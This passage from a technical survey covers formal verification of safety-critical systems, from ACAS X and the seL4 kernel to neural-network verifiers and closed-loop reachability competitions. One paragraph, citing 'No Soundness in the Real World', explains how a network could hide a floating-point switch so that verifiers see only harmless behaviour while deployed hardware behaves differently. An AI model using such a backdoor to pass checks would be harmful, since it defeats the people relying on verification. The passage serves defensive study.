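At 20 m/s, with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and t = 0.5 seconds, the left side is 10.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 metres. The car may therefore accelerate for another half-second if it is 60 metres from the obstacle, but must brake if it is 50 metres away. This rule ensures that the invariant holds at the end of the half-second, and therefore throughout it, because the margin only shrinks while the car accelerates.

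KeYmaera X, the theorem prover that Strauss and Mitsch used for the following distance, can check every step of such an argument. People have traditionally found the invariant themselves, although Donaldson reports that language models have become very good at finding it.

### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) used KeYmaera X to study ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing for large aircraft. If another aircraft is on a dangerous course, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb, or not to descend. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

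ACAS X selects its advice from a table of scores that divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. Jeannin and colleagues therefore first worked out where each piece of advice is safe, without using the table. For example, the advice may be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. In their model, the pilot then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The lowest path that complies accelerates at exactly a quarter of gravity and then climbs at exactly 1,500 feet per minute. Every other compliant path lies above it, so the advice is safe if the other aircraft always stays far enough below the lowest path or far enough to the side.

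They proved that if all the advice meets this condition, no near collision ever occurs. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, gives the theorem in a form that is, slightly simplified,

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

"init" lists some basic starting conditions, and L is the safety condition, which does the same job as the stopping distance in the braking example. The test ?L lets new advice through only if it satisfies L, and "∪ skip" allows the old advice to stand. "acc" is the pilot's choice of acceleration, and "nocol" means there is no near collision.

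Some advice would be unsafe to follow forever but is acceptable because ACAS X can correct it a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues proved a looser condition for these cases, then compared both conditions with the real table. The table holds scores for 648 billion situations, and checking them took about eight days on 480 processor cores. They counted a situation as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition even though other available advice would have met it.

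About 15 billion of the 196 billion situations checked against the stricter condition were counterexamples. For the looser condition, the number was between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how fast the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft may accelerate. Not all of these situations are dangerous, because the conditions are cautious and reject some safe advice.

Some of them are clearly dangerous within the model. In one, an aircraft climbing at 1,980 feet per minute is 4,000 feet from an intruder that is 600 feet higher and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If neither changes course, they are about 560 feet apart vertically when they pass. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb, and levelling off at once leaves them about 30 feet apart unless later advice corrects the mistake. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was already working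 on it.

In another case, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes five seconds to respond, no later advice can prevent a near collision, but advice to climb at the start would have prevented it.

The safety conditions have proofs, but the comparison with the table was only a very thorough test. ACAS X interpolates between the stored situations, and Jeannin and colleagues did not check the values in between. They also assumed exact knowledge of both aircraft's positions and an intruder that flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) relaxed the last assumption by modelling the encounter as a game in which the intruder can manoeuvre within limits. They proved that, under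 certain conditions, the pilot can always avoid a collision. One condition is that the intruder is not the more manoeuvrable aircraft.

Such proofs take a lot of human work. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) puts it at hundreds of hours for the original proof, and presents a way to generate part of that proof automatically. Researchers have also trained neural networks to replace the table, and verifying those networks requires other methods.

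### Proving the code itself

The ACAS X theorem describes aircraft and the advice they receive, so it can't rule out programming errors in the onboard computer. Ruling those out requires a proof about the code. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls what every other program on a computer may read, change or use.

The main theorem about seL4 is that its C code never does anything its specification does not allow. The specification describes in abstract terms how the kernel should respond to each request. The proof shows that if the kernel's data match the specification before a request, they still match afterwards, so the match is an invariant. Further proofs show that no program can change data without permission.

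The kernel has 8,700 lines of C. Donaldson puts the main proof at about 165,000 lines, or 200,000 with its libraries and other supporting material. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the design and code took two person-years, the proof took 11, and work on tools took another nine. When the developers later added one feature, they needed about a person-year to update the proof.

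Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 of the C lines as verified, which left out the start-up code and 600 lines of assembly language. Gaps like these can matter. Fisher and colleagues describe a test that found 325 bugs in C compilers, including some in CompCert, which has a correctness proof. CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. Six years of processor time spent on testing turned up no bugs of this kind in the verified part.

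### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in a programme called HACMS. The test vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. Professional attackers with access to all the source code first spent six weeks trying to break into the original vehicles, and found serious weaknesses in each one.

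Engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They used seL4 to confine the camera software, which ran on ordinary Linux, to a compartment of its own. Commands could reach the flight computer only through a trusted component that checked whether they came from the ground station. Fisher and colleagues and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* report what the attackers achieved:

| Test | What the attackers could do | What they could not do |
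|---|---|---|
| Original vehicles | Take over the quadcopter in flight; crash the helicopter or send it anywhere | |
| Rebuilt vehicles, attacked remotely | | Break in within six weeks |
| Rebuilt vehicles, with full control of the camera's compartment | Destroy the camera software | Leave the compartment or disrupt the flight |
| Helicopter in flight, February 2017, with malicious camera software and an infected USB stick | Compromise some subsystems | Affect the safe operation of the aircraft |

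The third test is the strongest evidence because the attackers started inside the vehicle, where only the separation between compartments could stop them. But their failure over six weeks does not prove that the vehicle was secure. They were not allowed to tamper with the hardware, and radio jamming could still cut the vehicle off from its operator. Much of the other software had weaker guarantees than the kernel, and some of it was written in a programming language that prevents memory errors but not wrong calculations. The argument linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole helicopter also remained informal.

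The approach was still in use in 2025, when Collins Aerospace reported running software for a multi-drone surveillance mission on seL4, in a simulation that included real hardware.

### Checking choices against beliefs

A kernel can keep unauthorized commands away from the flight computer, but it cannot check whether an authorized command is sensible. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the survey with Luckcuck, have worked on verifying how rational agents choose commands. In this field, rational agents are conventional programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Because the program stores its beliefs separately, a specification can refer to them.

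For example, the rules of the air require two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. For a pilotless aircraft, a specification could be

G(B(aircraft ahead) → X(turn right))

where B means "the agent believes that". A model checker tries every combination of sensor reports the model allows and follows the agent's decisions in each. It might find, for instance, that an agent ignores the other aircraft if a low-fuel warning arrives at the same moment. The survey lists applications of this method to a pilotless aircraft, a satellite and a rescue robot.

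A proof of the formula shows that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, but not that the beliefs are true. If the radar misses the other aircraft, the agent never believes that the aircraft is there, so it flies straight on, possibly into a collision, and still satisfies the formula.

Because of this limit, engineers can replace the radar without repeating the proof, as long as the new one produces the same kinds of report. They can also measure the radar's accuracy separately. If it detects 98 per cent of the aircraft that approach head-on, the agent will choose to turn right in at least 98 per cent of those encounters, and no proof about the agent's choices can improve that figure.

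## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

A verifier has only the weights of a trained neural network to work from, not modes, beliefs or plans, so a proof has to show what values the weighted sums can take. An engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier must then either prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition, or find an input that doesn't.

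If the network takes a few physical quantities as input, the region can describe real situations, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead. If it takes images, the region usually consists of one photograph and all images that differ from it slightly. The condition is then that the network gives them all the same label, which researchers call local robustness. A network is δ-robust at an input x if the label stays the same whenever no component of x changes by more than δ.

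### A network with two hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

How large can y get? Three methods give three different answers.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the smallest and largest value at each step. Both sums lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose, because interval arithmetic ignores that both sums depend on x₂. The first sum reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both be 2.

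A better method replaces each ReLU with a straight line that never falls below it. For a sum z between −2 and 2, the line (z + 2)/2 meets the ReLU at both ends and lies above it in between. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, so this method keeps the connection that intervals lose. The bound is still too high because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each line has the value 1.5 while each ReLU outputs only 1.

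The third method considers cases. A ReLU is on if its sum is positive and off if it is negative. (At exactly zero, either description fits.)

| First unit | Second unit | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2x₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, and the network reaches it at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The methods settle different claims:

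| Method | Upper bound | y ≤ 3 | y ≤ 2.5 | y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Straight lines | 3 | Proved | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| All cases | 2 | Proved | Proved | Disproved by x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |

All three methods are sound, but only the last is complete, and it can be extremely slow. Each undecided unit, meaning one that could be either on or off within the region, doubles the possible number of cases, so 300 undecided units can mean 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

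Smaller regions usually leave fewer units undecided. If x₁ lay between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4, both sums would always be positive, so both units would be on. Then y would equal 2x₁, and only one case would need checking.

### Exact solvers

Within a single case, the whole network is linear, so a verifier can use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for problems with linear constraints. Checking every case this way is feasible only for very small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a solver that avoids checking most of the cases. Earlier specialized tools had handled networks with one layer of 10 to 20 hidden units, and Reluplex could handle 300 units in six layers.

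Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU and one for the value after it, and temporarily allows values that don't match under the ReLU. It searches for a violation of the property, fixing these mismatches one by one. To test the claim that y in the example stays below 1.5, the search could start with every variable at zero, then set y to 1.5 by raising the first unit's output to 1.5. That unit's sum is still zero, so the search raises it to 1.5 too. The inputs then have to add up to 1.5, and x₁ = x₂ = 0.75 does this. These inputs make the second unit's sum zero, which matches its output, so the search has found a counterexample without splitting anything into cases.

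If the same unit keeps needing repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs. After a split, the solver recalculates the bounds on the other units, which often determines whether many of them are on or off. In their experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

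The Reluplex paper compares its algorithm with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about aircraft networks, with a limit of four hours for each problem. Two well-known solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. Reluplex can still take exponentially long on an unfavourable network, because the verification problem is NP-complete.

Marabou, a successor from 2019, extends the approach to other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several values. It can also split a question into parts and work on them in parallel.

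### Bounds first, cases only where necessary

The fastest verifiers now start with bounds and split units only if the bounds are too loose. Linear bound propagation applies the straight-line method to networks with many layers. It puts one line above each undecided ReLU and one below it. It then works back from the output, replacing the units in each layer with their lines, until only a linear expression in the inputs remains. The largest value of that expression over the region is easy to calculate.

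A ReLU has only one best line above it, but any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below it. The choice of lower line can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the claim is that y in the example never falls below −0.5. Lower lines with slope 1 give y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, so they don't prove the claim. Lower lines with slope 0 give y ≥ 0, which does prove it. The verifier α,β-CROWN improves these slopes step by step, much as training improves a network's weights. The α in its name refers to this process.

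If the best lines still aren't good enough, the verifier uses branch-and-bound. To prove that y is at most 2.5, for instance, it needs to improve on the bound of 3, so it splits the first unit:

- If the first unit is off, y is just the second ReLU, which is at most 2. This branch is finished.
- If the first unit is on, the line for the second unit gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. This still reaches 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the verifier splits the second unit as well. Both of the resulting cases give at most 2.

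This proof needs three cases instead of four, but the reduction is much greater in a large network. If 300 units are undecided and a branch ends after ten splits, the verifier avoids up to 2²⁹⁰ cases in that branch alone. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using each split's condition, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, when calculating the next bounds.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Dividing the range of x₁ at 0 and 0.5 and drawing new lines for each part gives upper bounds on y of 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, which also proves that y is at most 2.5. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but an image has thousands. PyRAT, a French verifier, can split the inputs of small networks and the units of larger ones.

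### The aircraft networks

The standard test for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its table of scores exceeded 2 gigabytes, and engineers worried about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks that total less than 3 megabytes.

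There is one network for each combination of previous advice and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores each possible piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3, for example, covers encounters in which an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft, with both aircraft travelling at 960 feet per second or more. In all such encounters, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex took just under eight hours in total to prove this for all 42 networks they tested.

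Some properties applied to only one network and others to as many as 45, which made 171 pairs of a property and a network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 pairs, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on five. The 166 pairs it resolved took about ten days of computing.

Of the 36 violations, 35 concerned property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice. The property was stricter than they needed. The other violation was a real discrepancy, in which a network that should have advised either "clear of conflict" or continuing a weak left turn advised neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

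They also tested local robustness at five points. Proofs took much longer for wider regions. For one of these points, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

The same networks are now easy to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give results for 186 combinations, since the competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Three verifiers settled every combination within the limit of about two minutes each, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. The six properties that apply to a single network show the change most clearly:

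| Property | Result | Reluplex, 2017 | PyRAT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: turn hard right for a near intruder on the left | Proved | 5.4 hours | 3.2 seconds |
| 6: no alert for a distant intruder | Proved | 50 hours | 10.3 seconds |
| 7: no strong turn when the height difference is large | Violated | Unfinished | 1.8 seconds |
| 8: stay with a weak left turn or clear the conflict | Violated | 11.1 hours | 1.4 seconds |
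| 9: turn hard left for a near intruder despite earlier advice to turn right | Proved | 27.7 hours | 2.1 seconds |
| 10: no alert for a distant intruder (another network) | Proved | 5.5 hours | 1.6 seconds |

Better hardware accounts for part of the improvement, because PyRAT ran on a machine with a modern graphics processor. But the networks are tiny, with about 13,000 weights each. The properties also concern only the advice the networks give, so proving all ten would not show that aircraft following it stay apart.

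### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has compared neural network verifiers every year since 2020. Researchers submit verifiers and propose benchmarks, and the organizers run the verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Each benchmark instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and 13 verifiers took part. The 2025 competition had 16 main benchmarks and seven ranked verifiers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

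A correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, earns 10 points. A wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. Guessing therefore raises the score on average only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. To stop large benchmarks from dominating the ranking, the organizers scale the scores so that the best verifier on each benchmark gets 100.

If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample, so the competition catches a false proof only if someone finds an input that refutes it. One benchmark addresses this by including violations that ordinary search methods have trouble finding.

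The results for five of the verifiers were:

| Verifier | Settled | Proved | Violations found | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (94%) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 (92%) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 (79%) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78%) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 (46%) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025. Vibecheck, which came second, was new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Marabou did not compete, although its developers contributed a benchmark.

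α,β-CROWN's 94 per cent slightly overstates how advanced the field is. Nearly a third of the instances, 1,080 in all, come from a single benchmark of very small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN settled all of these and 91 per cent of the rest. Many of the instances are also easy by current standards. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits the problem into cases, settled almost half of all instances.

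### Large networks and hard benchmarks

The number of weights turns out to be a poor guide to difficulty:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Inputs | Instances | Settled by the best verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet (small photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
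| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100% (next best: 62%) |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property covers a region around a single photograph. Some properties allow changes to only one pixel and others to every pixel. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look much like the original, so it doesn't show how the network classifies a different photograph.

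Most weights in the traffic-sign networks can only be +1 or −1, and the units' outputs jump abruptly instead of changing gradually like a ReLU's. α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 instances, but no verifier proved any instance robust.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are also difficult to verify because they multiply together values that each depend on the input, so splitting units into on and off doesn't make them linear. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers, and their designers simplified one standard component to make verification easier. The networks classify only about 60 per cent of test images correctly. Each property allows every colour value to change by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

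A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. This benchmark is badly suited to confirming ACT's result, which would be a large advance. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which a search found a counterexample, so a verifier that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 100 per cent. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The 123 proofs by α,β-CROWN are a safer indication of what verifiers can do with small transformers.

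Some benchmarks are designed to make image regions more meaningful. In one, a first network generates camera images of a car at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs, one for the distance and four for other variations in the scene, and checks whether the estimate is close to the chosen distance. The best verifiers settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving eight and finding violations in 12. The proofs cover a range of distances and scenes instead of small changes to one picture, but they only apply to scenes that the first network can generate, so they don't cover fog if that network never produces it.

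### Training a network to be verifiable

Engineers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces a network's errors on individual examples. Certified training also calculates a bound on the worst error in a region around each example, often with intervals, and reduces that bound. This favours networks for which simple bounds are accurate.

The network y = 2 × ReLU(x₁), for example, has the same maximum as the two-unit network, and intervals give it exactly. Its output doesn't depend on x₂, so there is no connection for the interval calculation to lose, but the network would be less accurate if x₂ mattered. Certified training can similarly reduce a network's accuracy in exchange for making it easier to verify.

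Ladner and colleagues give figures for image classifiers trained in this way. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN also proves robustness within 1,000 seconds:

| CIFAR-10 network | Allowed change per colour value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
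| Wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wider | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training for robustness to larger changes greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the networks trained for 8/255 misclassify more than 40 per cent of them. For the smaller change, the wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If every image the verifier left unsettled were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 per cent, against 72.6 for the standard network. The verifier's speed may be limiting the result as much as the network is.

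The competition included 60 instances from these networks and two similar ones. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, or 63 per cent. Among the main benchmarks, it did worse only on the vision transformers. The share was low partly by design, since 18 of the 60 were instances that α,β-CROWN had already failed to settle in 1,000 seconds, and the competition's time limit averaged only six minutes.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

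Most of these proofs treat the network as a formula over the real numbers. A computer rounds almost every result to a fixed number of digits, so the program that runs on an aircraft or in a car doesn't calculate exactly the same function.

Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. If the computer does the subtraction before adding 1, it gets 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many small processors, and the order of addition can vary with the hardware and software, and even from one run to the next.

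*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers should therefore target the deployed program. The paper warns that an attacker could design a network whose behaviour depends on where it runs. For example, they could build the sum above into a network and use the result as a switch. In exact arithmetic the switch is always 1, so a verifier would examine only the harmless behaviour. On a machine that adds in the other order, the switch would be 0 and the network would do something else. A verifier that calculates more precisely would still miss this, because it wouldn't be analyzing the function the machine computes.

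A wide margin offers some protection for an honestly designed network. Rounding errors in the two-unit example are less than a millionth, so they cannot push its output from 2 to above 2.5. But they could easily push it above 2, so a proof that y never exceeds 2 might not hold on a real machine. Large networks accumulate many more rounding errors, and an engineer would have to bound their total before relying on a margin.

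Verifiers also make rounding errors. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. Their soundness theorem applies to the algorithm with exact arithmetic, not to the program that produced the aircraft results. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

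The competition has had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding affects the answer. Earlier rules allowed small violations of the specification, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organizers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalize a competitor that reported a proof.

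These rules make the scoring repeatable, though another computer might still classify a borderline case differently. They also don't check whether a "proved" answer is correct. Running the network once is enough to confirm a counterexample, but a verifier that answers "proved" currently supplies no evidence. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require a proof that a separate program can check.

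## Proving the whole loop of sensing, deciding and moving

Each proof about the ACAS Xu networks covers their advice at a single moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a series of such advice, because every turn changes the situation the networks respond to next. The controller, the machine and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each affects the next. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, treat proofs about this loop as a separate line of research from proofs about the network alone.

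Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that an aircraft following the networks' advice never comes within 500 feet of an intruder at the same height. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They still found near collisions within a minute. In one, a faster aircraft was catching up from behind, and the aircraft with ACAS Xu was already moving clear of its path when the networks' advice turned it back into that path.

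They searched backwards from every possible near collision. For each one, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier positions remained or the aircraft were far enough apart for the encounter to begin. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the networks' inputs.

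This method produced a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, and it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. At slightly lower speeds the proof failed, and Bak and Tran found a near collision for the original networks at 964 feet per second, in an encounter that began with the aircraft at different heights. In 150 million random simulations of such encounters, near collisions occurred only when the aircraft with ACAS Xu was flying at 343 feet per second or slower.

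### Computing a reachable set

Most closed-loop verifiers work forwards from a given set of starting states. They calculate the reachable set, which contains every state the system can get to within a given time. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so they use an over-approximation, a simpler and larger set that is certain to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe.

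Suppose a car corrects its position in the lane every half-second. It is x metres to the right of the centre, and the controller moves it by u = −0.5x, half the way back. The car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre and must stay within 1 metre of it. A simple verifier goes through these steps:

1. Take the box of possible positions, from −0.2 to 0.2.
2. Bound the controller's output over that box. Here u lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For a neural network, bound propagation does this job.
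3. Add the two ranges. The next position must lie between −0.3 and 0.3.
4. Check that this new box contains no unsafe position, then start again from it.

The true positions after one step lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The box is three times too wide because step 3 combines the two ranges as if they were unrelated, so a car on the right could receive the correction meant for a car on the left. The next step then starts from a box that is already too large:

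| Step | Greatest true distance from the centre | Greatest distance in the verifier's box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |
| 3 | 0.025 m | 0.675 m |
| 4 | 0.0125 m | 1.0125 m |

By the fourth step, the car is within 13 millimetres of the centre, but the verifier can no longer prove that it has stayed in the permitted area.

One remedy is to keep the formula x + u = 0.5x instead of separate ranges for x and u, which gives the exact answer here. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses boxes by default and carries formulas across several steps only where the boxes fail to prove the property. With complicated motion, the formulas are approximate too, and they take longer to compute.

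Rotation causes another kind of error. If a square set turns by 45 degrees, the upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight turns the true set is back where it began, but if each turn starts from the previous box, the final box is 16 times as wide as the set. Akinwande and colleagues report their sets as upright boxes. They think this is why their tool took 79 seconds on a steering problem that CORA, a verifier with more flexible shapes, solved in 13.

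Splitting the starting box into pieces also tightens the bound. In the lane example, two pieces reduce the bound after one step from 0.3 metres to 0.2, four reduce it to 0.15 and eight to 0.125. But every piece still grows by half at each step, so keeping the pieces equally narrow for ten more steps would take about 58 times as many pieces. The number of variables matters even more. Cutting each side of the box into four gives four pieces with one variable, but nearly 17 million with the 12 variables of a small drone.

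Tools therefore try to split only where it helps most. When Akinwande and colleagues limited their tool to 96 pieces on two problems, splitting sets partway through the run as well as at the start made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller.

### The cruise-control benchmark

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition has a category for closed loops with neural network controllers. Four tools took part in this category in 2026, all running on the same machine, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the results.

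In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that is 79 to 100 metres ahead. The front car is travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s and the rear car at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The front car then receives a command to accelerate at −2 m/s², that is, to brake. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration, using its speed, the gap, the relative speed and two fixed settings. For the next five seconds, the gap must always be at least

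10 + 1.4 × (rear car's speed)

which is 52 metres at 30 m/s.

The starting box has six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. A verifier first bounds the network's command for every gap and speed in the box. It then encloses everywhere the cars could be during the next 0.1 seconds, using equations that account for the short time each car takes to reach its commanded acceleration. After 50 such rounds, the proof succeeds if the smallest possible gap was always larger than the largest required gap.

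All four tools proved the property. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. The fourth, immrax, took 0.12 seconds but solved a slightly different problem, in which the network adjusts its command continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

The rear car can easily satisfy the property. The front car travels about 139 metres in the five seconds. If the rear car held 30.2 m/s, it would travel 151 metres, leaving a gap of at least 67 metres when only 52.3 is required. To break the rule, it would have to accelerate at about 0.8 m/s² while the front car braked. The proof rules this out for every starting state in the box, but it covers only the five seconds, and the front car is still travelling at about 23 m/s when they end.

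### The other benchmarks

The competition had 12 benchmarks, some with several controllers. These are the results for all of them except VerticalCAS, with a dash where a tool reported no result:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s | Proved, 0.1 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | Proved, 2 to 9 s | Proved, 3 to 7 s | Proved, 0.1 to 66 s | Two proved, under 0.1 s |
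| Unicycle | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 11 s | Proved, 7 s | – |
| Single pendulum | Proved, 4 s | Proved, 0.6 s | Proved, 4 s | Violated, 0.03 s |
| Double pendulum, first controller | Unsettled | Proved, 67 s | Proved, 14 min | – |
| Double pendulum, second controller | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 1 s | Violated, 0.4 s | – |
| Airplane | Violated, 7 s | Violated, 6 s | Violated, 2 s | – |
| Attitude control | Proved, 5 s | Proved, 3 s | Proved, 7 s | Unclear |
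| Quadrotor drone | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 58 min | Unsettled | – |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | Proved, 412 s | Proved, 135 s | Unsettled | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | Proved, 2 s | Proved, 22 s | Proved, 8 s | Proved, 33 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Smaller box only, 227 s | Unsettled | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unsettled | – | Unsettled | – |

For the single pendulum, the verification result can depend on how the controller's timing is modelled. Three tools proved that the controller meets the specification when it acts at fixed intervals, while immrax found that it violates the specification when it acts continuously. These results can both be correct because they concern different systems. For attitude control, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.

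Splitting the starting box can take a long time. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided the box into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only with a box a hundredth as wide in each of six directions, which has a trillionth of the volume.

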